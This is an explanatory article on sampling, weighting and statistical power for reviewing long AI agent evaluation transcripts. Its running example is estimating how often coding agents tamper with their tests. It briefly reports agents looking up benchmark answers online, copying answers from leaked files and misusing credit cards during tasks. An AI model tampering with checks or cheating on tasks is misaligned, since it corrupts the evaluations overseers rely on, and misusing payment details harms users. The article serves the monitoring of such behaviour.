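# Sampling and Statistical Power in Evaluating Long Multi-Turn Transcripts

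## What is being measured and why only a sample is read

To evaluate an AI agent or chatbot, an evaluator gives it a set of problems and records everything it does on each attempt in a transcript. A score at the end shows whether the attempt succeeded, and the text before it shows what the system did, including whether it refused, cheated or gave up. Agents now work for hours or days at a stretch, and a single evaluation can produce more text than a team could read in a year. Evaluators therefore read part of it and infer the rest, as a pollster infers a country's views from a thousand interviews. Sampling theory covers what to read and how far to generalise from it. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a stated size if the difference exists.

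Scores alone can hide why an agent failed and how it behaved. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes a case study of agents built on nine models. One agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered the model provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. In a pass rate, these attempts count the same as failures of skill. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that some agents searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and others misused credit cards while booking flights.

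### Transcripts, runs, tasks and variants

A transcript contains, in order, the prompts, the model's messages, its calls to tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and whatever the tools return. The logs around it can also hold timestamps, token counts, error codes and scores (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*). A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, roughly three quarters of an English word. A turn is one output by the model under evaluation, together with the input it answers.

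These records are nested, with runs grouped under tasks. A task is one problem with a fixed prompt and setup, and a run is one attempt at it. Runs of the same task differ because language models usually generate text partly at random. A variant is the model, training checkpoint, prompt or setup being compared. The AI Security Institute's study produced 6,390 transcripts from 71 cybersecurity tasks and nine models, which works out to ten runs per task for each model.

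The word "sample" is used in different ways. Dubois and colleagues ran 40 tasks ten times each and counted 400 "samples", one for each run. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, a paper on software for reading long transcripts, use "sample" for the task and "epoch" for the attempt. To a statistician, a sample is the part of a population that someone examines.

Evaluators also do not always run every model on every benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 runs from 54 models and 13 scaffolds (software that connects a model to its tools), but many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing because agent evaluations are expensive. Two models' average scores can therefore differ simply because the models were given different tasks.

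### How much text there is

Kapoor and colleagues released logs containing 2.5 billion tokens of model calls from 21,730 runs, an average of about 115,000 tokens per run. Some runs are far longer. Pilditch and colleagues describe an agent that, together with its sub-agents, generated almost 13 million tokens in one attempt to write a machine-learning paper. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations that require 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task and concludes that nobody can review them by hand. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark in which agents rebuild entire programs without seeing the source code, allows up to 10 billion tokens per attempt, though a typical attempt may use less.

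The larger figures need some care, because tokens processed and tokens to read are different things. As *FlowPlan* (2026) explains, each model call receives the whole conversation so far. Caching (storing the work already done on the repeated text) lowers the bill but not the number of tokens processed. Suppose a run has 100 turns and each adds 2,000 tokens. The transcript is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 2,000 tokens at the first turn, 4,000 at the second and so on:

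2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens.

That is about fifty times the length of the transcript. With turns of equal size, this growth in input is quadratic, although *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang et al., 2026) calls it exponential. At fifty to one, a task that consumes 100 million tokens leaves about 2 million tokens of distinct text, the length of fifteen novels. The ratio depends on the number of turns and on how the scaffold manages the conversation, so an evaluator planning a review should measure the stored transcripts rather than estimate their length from the billed tokens.

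Length also varies from run to run. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 coding tasks and found that runs of the same task differed by up to a factor of 30 in total tokens. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

### Two budgets

Producing runs and reading them both take resources. Producing them takes money and waiting time. One run on one of MirrorCode's largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600. At the cheaper end, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 for evaluating one agent on a selection of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues had used.

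The reading budget is the tokens, money or human time available for reviewing the results. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about ten hours to read one transcript of 200,000 tokens. Pilditch and colleagues treat the shortage of reviewer attention and the shortage of repeated runs as separate problems. They are right to, because paying for more runs adds to the unread transcripts, and paying for closer reading doesn't add any runs.

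Scanners, which are automated readers that label transcripts or parts of them, therefore do most of the reading. A scanner may be a simple search for a phrase, or a language model that follows a written rubric. A language model can process only a limited number of tokens in one call, and this limit, called the context window, has to cover the rubric, the transcript and the reply. The smallest window among the models tested in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) was 200,000 tokens. A transcript of that length overflows the window once the evaluator adds instructions, and the 13-million-token research run would fill it 65 times.

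An agent can produce a transcript longer than its own context window by using compaction. In the scaffold McFadyen and colleagues used, whenever the running conversation passed 130,000 tokens, a summary written by the model replaced earlier turns. This works tolerably for an agent that has to keep going, but it is risky for a reader looking for one rare act, since the summary may omit the act. The usual alternative is to split the transcript into chunks and give the reader each chunk on its own, but this separates an event from the context that explains it.

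### A worked example

For example, an evaluator might want to know whether variant B of a coding agent tampers with the tests that check its work more often than variant A does. Each variant attempts each of 40 tasks 10 times, producing 400 transcripts per variant and 800 in all. At 200,000 tokens each, the transcripts total 160 million tokens, but the reading budget is 20 million.

The budget is enough to read either 100 transcripts from beginning to end, 50 per variant, or 25,000 tokens, one eighth, of every transcript. Coverage, the share of the text that somebody or something reads, is 12.5% either way. The evaluator can learn quite different things from the two approaches, depending on the quantity to be estimated. More runs would not increase the amount that can be read. With 20 attempts per task there would be 1,600 transcripts, and the budget would still cover 100 full readings, or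 one sixteenth of each transcript.

### Which rate?

How often the agent tampers can be measured in at least three ways. The share of runs with the behaviour is the fraction of runs that contain at least one tampering event. Events per turn is the total number of events divided by the total number of turns. The share of tasks affected is the fraction of tasks with an event in at least one run.

Suppose every run lasts 100 turns. Variant A tampers once in each of the ten runs of four particular tasks, and never in other tasks. Variant B tampers five times in one run of each task, and in no other runs.

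| Quantity | Variant A | Variant B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of runs | 40 of 400 = 10% | 40 of 400 = 10% |
| Events per turn | 40 of 40,000 = 0.1% | 200 of 40,000 = 0.5% |
| Share of tasks affected | 4 of 40 = 10% | 40 of 40 = 100% |

Depending on the measure, the variants are identical, B is five times worse, or B is ten times worse, and all three answers are correct. The share of runs matters to someone giving the agent a single job, while the number of events matters to someone staffing a monitoring desk. The concentration in four tasks is the most useful fact in the table for a developer looking for the trigger.

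Each quantity also depends on things other than the agent's disposition to tamper. Suppose two variants both tamper in 5% of runs on every task, but one is run three times per task and the other ten times. About 14% of tasks will show at least one case for the first variant, against about 40% for the second, and the gap comes entirely from the number of runs. This is a sampling artefact, an apparent difference (or apparent absence of one) that comes from what the evaluator ran or read. The share of runs that contain an event also depends on run length. At a constant 0.1% chance per turn, 9.5% of 100-turn runs contain an event, against 18% of 200-turn runs.

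Published figures mix these denominators. The AI Security Institute reports refusals as a share of attempts, but it reports giving up on hard tasks as a share of messages. Among agents that gave up, about 30% of messages said so in some form. Readers can't tell from these two figures which problem affected more runs.

The evaluator must also choose whether to measure tampering on the 40 tasks alone or across the wider population of similar tasks. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, makes the same distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Further runs of the same 40 tasks reduce the uncertainty about those tasks, but they cannot show how the agent would behave on other tasks. If behaviour varies a lot between tasks,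 the uncertainty about other tasks may be larger. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

### Error bars, tests and power

Say the evaluator reads 50 randomly chosen transcripts of variant A in full and finds tampering in five. The estimate is 10%. Another 50 transcripts would probably have given a slightly different figure, and the standard error measures how much such estimates vary from sample to sample. For a proportion p from n independent observations it is

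SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.1 × 0.9/50) = 0.042,

or 4.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. The common shortcut, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 1.7% to 18.3%. With so few events the shortcut is crude, and the Wilson interval, which suits small counts better, runs from 4.3% to 21.4%. Charts often show only one standard error either side. Ian Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that such bars have only about a 68% chance of capturing the true value, although people tend to treat them as near certain.

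Now suppose that 50 transcripts of variant B contain ten cases, or 20%. A significance test helps judge whether B is worse. It gives the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the variants did not differ. Here that probability, the p-value, is about 0.16. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one is not significant.

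The test can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a significant result where no difference exists, and the 0.05 threshold is meant to hold these to one in twenty. A false negative is a failure to detect a difference that does exist. Power is one minus the probability of a false negative. (Readers produce false positives and false negatives too, when they flag an innocent transcript or pass over a guilty one. Those are mistakes about single transcripts, and a study can suffer from both kinds at once.)

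If the true tampering rates are 10% for A and 20% for B, a comparison of 50 transcripts per variant has a power of about 29%. The evaluator will most likely report no significant difference, even though B tampers twice as often as A. With all 400 transcripts per variant, the power would be about 98%. Both figures are too high because they assume independent transcripts, and ten runs of one task tend to resemble each other.

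Benchmark papers seldom include this calculation. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That percentage is somewhat approximate, because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately across the whole questionnaire. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Arawjo has seen more error bars from AI companies lately, but almost all of them show standard errors, and most aren't clearly labeled.

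## Choosing which transcripts to read

The reading budget in the tampering example covers 50 full transcripts out of each variant's 400, so the evaluator has to choose which 50 to read. In simple random sampling, a computer draws them so that every possible set of 50 is equally likely. Opening the first 50 files is not a substitute, because if the files are in task order, the evaluator reads all ten runs of five tasks and nothing from the other 35.

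In stratified sampling, the evaluator sorts the transcripts into groups, or strata, by a recorded feature such as the task or the final score, then draws at random within each group. In targeted sampling, the evaluator picks the transcripts that look most promising. Statistics Canada's manual *Survey Methods and Practices* describes selection by judgement as fast and cheap, but warns that it requires the risky assumption that the chosen units are representative. Random selection takes more work, but it gives every transcript a chance of selection that the evaluator can calculate and use to compute both the estimate and its error bar.

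### Targeted reading is for discovery

An evaluator who doesn't yet know what an agent has been doing should look where problems are likely. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading transcripts from every score category and of different lengths, because patterns can differ a lot between short and long runs. They also suggest reading results that barely passed or failed, and tasks where repeated attempts got very different scores. For agents, they add runs that hit a token limit or came close to a message limit, which may point to faulty tools or a badly designed task. Successes after suspiciously few steps are worth reading because the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. Rare but important categories should get more than their proportional share of attention. Dubois and colleagues give the example of mental health crises that make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations.

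For example, suppose that in 4 of the 400 transcripts the agent copied its answer from a leaked file, and that all four are among the 12 successes that took fewer than five turns. Reading those 12 uncovers the leak, while a simple random sample of 50 transcripts misses all four cases 58% of the time.

But the evaluator can't use the 12 transcripts to estimate how often the agent cheats. A third of them contain cheating, compared with 1% of all 400, because the evaluator chose them for a feature that correlates with cheating. Dubois and colleagues therefore treat exploration as a source of hypotheses and call for systematic statistical analysis before anyone claims rigorous evidence.

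### Weighting by the chance of selection

Suppose 40 of variant A's 400 transcripts hit the token limit. The behaviour of interest appears in half of those 40 and in 5% of the other 360, which makes 20 + 18 = 38 cases, a true rate of 9.5%. An evaluator who doesn't know this rate reads 25 transcripts from each group and finds, on average, 12.5 cases among those that hit the limit and 1.25 among those that didn't. Dividing the 13.75 cases by 50 gives 27.5%, almost three times the true rate.

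The error comes from unequal chances of selection. A limit transcript had a chance of 25/40, or 62.5%, of being in the sample, whereas an ordinary one had a chance of 25/360, or about 7%. The remedy is to count each transcript by the inverse of its chance. A limit transcript then counts as 40/25 = 1.6 transcripts and an ordinary one as 360/25 = 14.4:

(12.5 × 1.6 + 1.25 × 14.4)/400 = (20 + 18)/400 = 9.5%.

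This works for any set of chances. Let yᵢ be 1 if transcript i shows the behaviour and 0 if not, let sᵢ be 1 if the evaluator reads it and 0 if not, and let πᵢ be its chance of selection. The weighted estimate for N transcripts is

(1/N) × Σ sᵢyᵢ/πᵢ.

Over many repetitions of the draw, sᵢ averages πᵢ, so the two cancel and the estimate averages (1/N) × Σ yᵢ, the true rate. Statisticians call this method the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The cancellation requires every πᵢ to be known and greater than zero. Hand-picked transcripts don't meet this requirement because nobody can say how likely the evaluator was to pick them.

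A large survey can fail in the same way. The textbook chapter *Two-phase random sampling* describes a European soil survey whose organisers chose about 22,000 sites from a larger land-use sample. Some sites in the larger sample had no chance of selection, and the chances of the rest are unknown. The results therefore cannot be weighted, and estimating an average for Europe requires a statistical model of the soil.

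Filtering transcripts before sampling also gives the removed ones no chance of being selected. In their example, Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs before analysing the rest. That is sensible for many purposes, but if an agent tends to crash its environment while tampering with it, the filter removes tampering cases, and weighting the sample cannot correct for their absence. The resulting rate applies only to completed runs and should be reported as such.

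Targeted reading can still contribute to an estimate if the evaluator selects transcripts by a rule rather than a hunch. For example, an evaluator with 400 transcripts might read all 12 of the suspiciously short successes. Each of these was certain to be selected, so each gets a weight of 1. If the evaluator then draws 38 transcripts at random from the remaining 388, each of those gets a weight of 388/38, or about 10.2. The weighted results from all 50 transcripts give a valid estimate of the rate across the full 400.

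### How selection creates or hides a difference

Unweighted rates are even more misleading in comparisons. If the evaluator reads 50 random transcripts of variant A and 25 from each group for an identical variant, the expected rates are 9.5% and 27.5%, and the 18-point gap comes entirely from the sampling. Unweighted rates can also hide a real difference. A random sample of a variant that truly shows the behaviour in 27.5% of its transcripts has the same expected rate as a sample of variant A with 25 transcripts from each group.

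Applying the same rule to every variant doesn't solve the problem. In the table, the evaluator reads 25 limit transcripts and 25 ordinary ones from each of three variants.

| Variant | Transcripts at the limit | Rate at the limit | Rate elsewhere | True rate | Unweighted rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 of 400 | 50% | 5% | 9.5% | 27.5% |
| B | 120 of 400 | 50% | 5% | 18.5% | 27.5% |
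| C | 40 of 400 | 10% | 9.4% | 9.5% | 9.7% |

Without weights, variants A and B have identical rates, even though B hits the limit three times as often and shows the behaviour almost twice as often. A also appears nearly three times worse than C, although their true rates are the same. With weights, all three estimates are right on average. B's weights are 120/25 = 4.8 and 280/25 = 11.2, which differ from A's even though the same rule was used for both variants.

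The rules may therefore also differ between variants, provided that the weights differ with them. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) proves this for randomised trials in which people grade only some of the participants' essays. The weighted estimate of the treatment's effect remains unbiased even if researchers form the strata after the trial, base them on a language model's provisional grades, and form them differently in the treatment and control groups.

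### Dividing the readings between groups

Weighting removes the bias but not the noise. With 25 readings per group, one additional case among the limit transcripts raises the estimate by 1.6/400, or 0.4 percentage points, while one among the ordinary transcripts raises it by 3.6 points. The estimate therefore depends mostly on whether the reader happens to find zero, one or two cases among the ordinary transcripts, which suggests reading more of them.

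The standard error of a stratified estimate is

SE = √(Σ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ),

where Wₕ is group h's share of all transcripts, pₕ its rate and nₕ the number read. For 50 readings, the possible divisions compare as follows.

| Design | Limit transcripts read | Ordinary transcripts read | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple random | about 5, by chance | about 45, by chance | 4.1 points |
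| Equal groups | 25 | 25 | 4.0 points |
| Proportional | 5 | 45 | 3.7 points |
| Neyman | 10 | 40 | 3.5 points |

Equal groups take more work than simple random sampling and hardly improve on it here. Proportional division does better simply because it fixes the number of limit transcripts at five, whereas a random draw could easily include two or eight. With simple random sampling, the evaluator would have to read about 71 transcripts to get down to 3.5 points.

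The best division, published by the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1934 and named after him, makes the number of readings in each group proportional to NₕSₕ, where Nₕ is the group's size and Sₕ is its standard deviation. For a yes-or-no behaviour, Sₕ is √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)). One more reading in group h reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) in proportion to (NₕSₕ)²/(nₕ(nₕ + 1)), where nₕ is the number of readings the group already has. If this gain is larger in one group than in another, moving a reading to the group with the larger gain helps. Under Neyman's division, the gains are roughly equal. NₕSₕ is 40 × 0.5 = 20 for the limit transcripts and 360 × 0.218 = 78.5 for the ordinary ones, so the limit transcripts should get 20/98.5, or about a fifth, of the 50 readings.

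*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) explains that, with two groups, dividing the sample in proportion to group size is optimal only if the groups have equal standard deviations, and dividing it equally is optimal only if NₕSₕ, a group's size times its standard deviation, is the same for both. In the worked case, equal division would be about right if only one of the 360 ordinary transcripts showed the behaviour.

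The formula can also account for reading time. Transcripts that hit a token limit are probably long, and if each transcript in group h takes time cₕ to read, the best number to read from that group is proportional to NₕSₕ/√cₕ. Suppose a transcript that hit the limit takes four times as long to read as an ordinary one. Reading 7 limit transcripts and 52 ordinary ones then takes the same time as reading 10 and 40, but lowers the standard error from 3.5 to 3.3 points.

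Neyman's rule needs the rates that the evaluator is trying to estimate, but rough guesses are good enough. A sample of 50 transcripts can include anywhere from 6 to 16 limit transcripts and still keep the standard error at or below 3.6 points. Guesses can come from an earlier version of the agent or from a cheaper model. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small language model to predict where a larger one's results on a multiple-choice test would vary most. Dividing the sample equally or proportionally reduced the mean squared error to about 91% of that of random sampling, and dividing it using the small model's predictions reduced it to about 84%. These gains are modest and smaller than in the worked case, where the groups differ by a factor of ten.

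Very small pilot samples give poor estimates of standard deviation. If the evaluator starts with ten ordinary transcripts, there is a 60% chance that none shows the behaviour. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and a rule that uses this estimate unadjusted assigns all further readings to the limit transcripts. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, measured the effect of such errors when estimating how often a classifier made mistakes on a set of online comments. They grouped the comments by the classifier's confidence. With 2,000 labels, the ideal division gave 703 to the least confident fifth. A rule that always used its current estimates gave that fifth 1,506, and its mean squared error was 34 times that of the ideal division. Equal division was at most 21% worse than the ideal at any budget. Their own method, which draws a plausible value for each group's variance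 at every step instead of using a single estimate, stayed within about 8% of the ideal. For an evaluator with 50 readings and no good prior information, proportional division is the safer choice.

Neyman allocation also optimizes only the precision of the overall average. Morikawa and colleagues warn that it can undersample small groups that matter for safety or fairness, and they recommend a minimum quota for each. It is not necessarily best when labels arrive one at a time and the evaluator must decide whether to accept a model update. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) shows that, under Neyman allocation, the evaluator may then rarely label the prompts that are delaying the decision.

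### Describing these transcripts or predicting new ones

The standard errors so far do not account for the total being only 400 transcripts. An evaluator who read all 400 would know exactly how many contain the behaviour, and a sample of 50 already covers an eighth of them. The finite-population correction adjusts for this by multiplying the variance by 1 − n/N. For a simple random sample of 50, the factor is 1 − 50/400 = 0.875, and the standard error falls from 4.1 to 3.9 points. In a stratified sample, each group has its own factor, and the standard error for the Neyman division falls from 3.5 to 3.2 points. When the sample is under 5% of the total, the correction is too small to matter.

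The finite population correction is appropriate when an evaluator wants to describe a fixed set of transcripts, such as how many of these 400 scores are invalid because the agent cheated. It is wrong for predicting how variants will behave in new runs, which is usually the purpose of comparing them. Suppose a reader goes through all 400 transcripts for each variant and finds 38 cases of cheating for variant A and 45 for variant B. B has more cases in this set, but another 400 runs of each could easily reverse the order. Even with every transcript read, the standard error for A's underlying rate is about 1.5 percentage points, assuming the runs are independent.

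When the goal is prediction, the 400 transcripts are a sample of the runs that the variant might have produced, and another batch wouldn't contain exactly 40 limit transcripts. The variance formula in *Two-phase random sampling* accounts for this by adding a term for the differences between group rates, divided by the 400 runs. In the worked case, this term raises the standard error of the Neyman division only from 3.48 to 3.55 points. It matters more when the batch is small or the group rates differ sharply.

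### Two-phase sampling

Token limits are a crude guide to where a behaviour occurs, and a scanner can often do better. In two-phase sampling, a cheap scanner screens every transcript. A more expensive reader, such as a person or a stronger model, then examines all or a share of the flagged transcripts, plus a random share of the unflagged ones. The screening results define the strata, and the weights work as before.

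Mass testing for COVID-19 shows why the unflagged share is essential. In *Validation testing to determine the sensitivity of lateral flow testing*, Ferguson, Dunn and colleagues (2021) report on 7,185 students without symptoms who took a rapid test. Two (0.03%) tested positive. The researchers then ran a more sensitive laboratory test on both positive samples and on 718 randomly chosen negative ones, and found six more infections. Each negative sample represented about ten students, so they estimated 2 + 60 = 62 infections, or 0.86%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.40% to 1.86%. If the laboratory had checked only the positives, it would have confirmed both and missed the other estimated 60. The six samples that the rapid test missed contained little virus. A scanner may likewise miss subtle cases, and then the flagged transcripts would be a poor guide to what the missed ones look like.

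Suppose a scanner flags 30 of variant A's 400 transcripts, and 20 of them are real cases. The other 18 cases are among the 370 unflagged transcripts. An evaluator with time to read 50 transcripts might check all 30 flagged ones and a random 20 unflagged ones, giving each of those 20 a weight of 370/20 = 18.5. If the evaluator finds one case among the 20, the estimate is (20 + 18.5)/400 = 9.6%, close to the true rate of 9.5%. If there are two, the estimate is 14.3%. About 36% of the time there are none, and the estimate drops to 5.0%. The formula then wrongly gives a standard error of zero. A Wilson interval for no cases in 20 extends to 16%, so as many as 60 unflagged transcripts could still contain the behaviour.

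This design estimates the rate among the 400 transcripts with a standard error of 4.3 points, worse than the 3.9 of a simple random sample, because it uses 30 readings on flagged transcripts, which make up only 7.5% of the total. Neyman's rule would assign 8 readings to flagged transcripts and 42 to unflagged ones, reducing the standard error to 3.1, but the reader would confirm only about seven cases instead of 21. An evaluator who wants incidents to study should therefore read the flagged transcripts, while one who wants a rate should use most of the readings on unflagged ones. These goals would conflict less with a better scanner. If it flagged 44 transcripts and caught 36 of the 38 cases, the best split would be 20 flagged and 30 unflagged, with a standard error of 1.4 points.

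Many scanners return a score rather than just a yes or no. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had three language models review transcripts of its agent evaluations for cheating and rate their confidence in each detection from 1 to 10. It reported the detections with an average rating of at least 5. Scores like these could define several strata. The middle scores, where cheating is about as likely as not, have the largest standard deviation and should be sampled at the highest rate, but some transcripts with the lowest scores still need to be read. Similarly, for a scanner that reports only positive detections, Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling and reviewing the transcripts it did not flag.

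The sampling plan may need to change once the screening results come in. In a study of depression in early pregnancy, *Accuracy of the Whooley questions and the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale*, the researchers planned to interview 54% of the women who screened positive on a short questionnaire and 6% of those who screened negative. Fewer women than expected screened positive, so they changed the target to 300 from each group and sampled one in six of the negatives. This does no harm if the records show which rate applied to each woman. A woman sampled at 6% represents about 17 women who screened negative, while one sampled at one in six represents six. An evaluator who raises the sampling rate halfway through a batch of transcripts needs to store the chance of selection with each transcript, because it can't be worked out afterwards from the labels.

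## Choosing which parts of a long transcript to read

The designs so far assume that a reader reads every selected transcript in full. In the tampering example, the same budget could instead cover 25,000 tokens, or one eighth, of every transcript. Sometimes partial reading is the only option, because a single transcript exceeds the scanner's context window. Whether a partial reading can find a behaviour depends mostly on how much text the reader needs to see to recognise it.

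### How much context a behaviour needs

A reader can spot a tool timeout from a single call and its output. To recognise test tampering, they need both the command and the task's instructions, which may have allowed the agent to edit the tests. To find a contradiction, they need to see both conflicting turns, which can be hundreds of turns apart. Slow drift, such as a chatbot's replies growing slightly more flattering every ten turns, may not be visible in any one passage.

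In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked the earliest mistake responsible for each of 486 failed agent runs. In the 400 runs from a customer-service benchmark, 52.4% of these mistakes conflicted with the task's instructions and 46.3% with something earlier in the run, such as a tool's output. In the 86 coding runs, the figures were 73.4% and 24.1%. A reader who sees an excerpt without the instructions therefore lacks the evidence for more than half of these mistakes. Putting the instructions at the top of every excerpt is a simple remedy.

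A reader who stops at an error would also miss any later repair. In a separate sample of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues found 331 errors that did not cause the failure, and the agents later repaired 205 of them. Similarly, Dubois and colleagues gave their scanner whole transcripts rather than letting it stop at the first refusal, because an agent might decline at first and then do the task.

### Ways of cutting a transcript down

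The crudest method is truncation, which keeps the opening of the transcript up to the window's limit and discards the rest. The reader sees the instructions and the agent's early plans but misses everything that comes later. The loss is serious because the mistakes that Qi and colleagues' annotators marked often fell in the middle or later, after the agent had gathered information. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports that language-model judges were less accurate on three benchmarks when the prompt was cut to fit. However, the truncated examples were also the longest and may have been harder anyway.

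Dubois and colleagues suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts in order to cover more of them. The reader learns what the task was and what the agent finally claimed. Comparing the two ends can also reveal slow drift, though not when it began. But this method misses anything in between that isn't visible in the final answer.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured that loss on a simulated customer-support desk by inserting single faults into copies of correct runs. Four of the six kinds of fault, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left the agent's reply unchanged. A language model that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching faultless runs just as often, so it could not tell the two apart. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each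 one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. Even then, it caught only 9 of 50 promises that Mohammadi had added to the replies. The original runs were only six steps long, so the experiment shows the effect of leaving text out, separately from the difficulty of reading a long transcript.

Passages from randomly chosen places in a transcript, called random windows, can be used to estimate a rate, just as randomly chosen transcripts can. If a window can start anywhere, though, it rarely covers the very beginning or end of the transcript, where agents plan and submit their work. Dividing the transcript into eight equal blocks and drawing one at random gives every part a one-in-eight chance of being read.

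What random windows lose is context. Suppose a reader can interpret an event only with the five turns before and after it, which makes 11 turns, or 22,000 tokens at 2,000 per turn. A 25,000-token window then has only 3,000 tokens to spare. Placed at random in a 200,000-token transcript, it contains the whole passage with probability

(25,000 − 22,000)/(200,000 − 22,000) = 1.7%,

compared with 11.6% for the 2,000-token event alone.

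With keyword windows, the reader searches the entire transcript for certain phrases and reads only the text around each match. Dubois and colleagues suggest about five turns on either side. Searching takes very little compute, and the method works very well for behaviours with a fixed vocabulary, such as error messages. It misses whatever the agent does without comment or describes in other words. When Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword, and the wording varied especially between generations of models. A newer model may therefore appear to refuse less often only because its refusals no longer contain the word "sorry".

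The evaluator can also filter by message type, as tools such as Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* allow. An evaluator who reads only tool calls can find a command that edits a test file, but will miss the reasoning that might show whether the edit was deliberate. Reading only the agent's messages misses any actions the agent never mentions. Filters can also remove more than the evaluator expects. In the 13-million-token research run that Pilditch and colleagues describe, keeping only the main agent's output would have removed the sub-agents' output, which made up 89% of the tokens.

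Chunking allows a reader to cover a transcript longer than its context window, but it doesn't reduce the amount of reading, since every token is still processed. Events that straddle a boundary can be missed, so evaluators often let the chunks overlap. An overlap of 5,000 tokens guarantees that any passage up to that length appears whole in at least one chunk. For a 200,000-token transcript in chunks of 25,000, this takes ten chunks and 245,000 tokens of reading. An overlap large enough for the 22,000-token passage above would take 60 chunks and about 1.5 million tokens, so larger chunks make more sense than larger overlaps. No practical overlap puts two turns that are 100,000 tokens apart in the same chunk. Each additional chunk also gives the reader another chance to raise a false alarm.

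Summarising in stages also covers the whole transcript. A model summarises each chunk, then summarises the summaries until the result fits, and the reader judges the final summary. This keeps the general course of the run, so the method suits checks for drift and for contradictions between major decisions. As with compaction, rare acts may be lost, here because the model condenses each chunk before it has seen the context that makes a detail important.

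Qi and colleagues' system reduces this problem by varying the level of detail. To judge a step, it uses the full text of that step and the task's instructions, medium-length summaries of the two previous steps, and brief notes on everything earlier. When they replaced the summaries with truncation, average accuracy at locating the mistake that caused the failure fell from 38.6% to 17.6%. This drop probably overstates the harm of truncation in general, because the same underlying model scored 30.1% when asked for the mistake in a single prompt with the same truncation. Missing history seems to do more damage when steps are judged one at a time.

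### The chance of finding an event

Suppose a reader sees a share f of a transcript, and one short event lies at a random place in it. The reader comes across the event with probability f. If there are k events at independent random places, the reader misses all of them with probability (1 − f)^k and so finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k.

A reader who reads a fraction f = 1/8 of a transcript has a 1 − (7/8)^5 = 48.7% chance of seeing at least one of five randomly placed events. To spot a contradiction between two randomly placed turns, the reader needs to see both, which has probability f², or 1/64.

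In the shared example, the expected number of detections per variant is the number given below multiplied by the share of runs with the behaviour. This assumes the reader recognises everything it sees.

| Behaviour in an affected run | One eighth of all 400 | 50 full readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One short event | 50 | 50 |
| Five short events, scattered at random | 195 | 50 |
| One contradiction between two turns | 6 | 50 |

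If 10% of runs are affected, reading a small part of every run turns up about 20 runs with repeated tampering, compared with five from full readings, but probably no more than one contradiction. The advantage for repeated tampering depends on the events being scattered through the run. If all five events in a run occur in one burst, a single window usually catches all or none of them, and the chance of detection falls to about one eighth. Using several shorter windows helps with bursts but provides less context around each event.

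Partial reading can also create a false difference between variants. In the first section's example, both variants tampered in 40 of 400 runs, but A did so once per affected run and B five times. A reader who sees one eighth of every transcript finds tampering in about 5 of A's runs and 20 of B's, or 1.25% against 4.9%. Both figures are far below the true rate of 10%, and the fourfold gap between them comes only from the partial reading. Event counts avoid this problem because multiplying the expected 5 events from A and 25 from B by eight gives the correct totals of 40 and 200.

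An evaluator who wants the share of runs with an event can estimate it with the inverse weights from the previous section. Whenever the randomly drawn block contains an event, the evaluator reads the rest of that transcript and counts the number of its eight blocks, m, that contain one. The transcript had an m/8 chance of being detected, so it counts as 8/m transcripts. For variant B, this would require about 20 more readings and add 3.4 million tokens to the 10 million already used.

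### When transcripts differ in length

Many scanners read a fixed number of tokens, whatever the length of the transcript. Suppose variant A's transcripts have 100,000 tokens and variant B's have 250,000. A 25,000-token window covers 25% of A's text and 10% of B's. If A tampers once in 20% of its runs and B once in 50%, the reader finds

A: 0.25 × 20% = 5%

B: 0.10 × 50% = 5%.

The variants look identical even though B is two and a half times as likely to tamper in a run. The reader can also report a difference where none exists. If both variants tampered in 20% of runs, the reader would report 5% for A and 2% for B.

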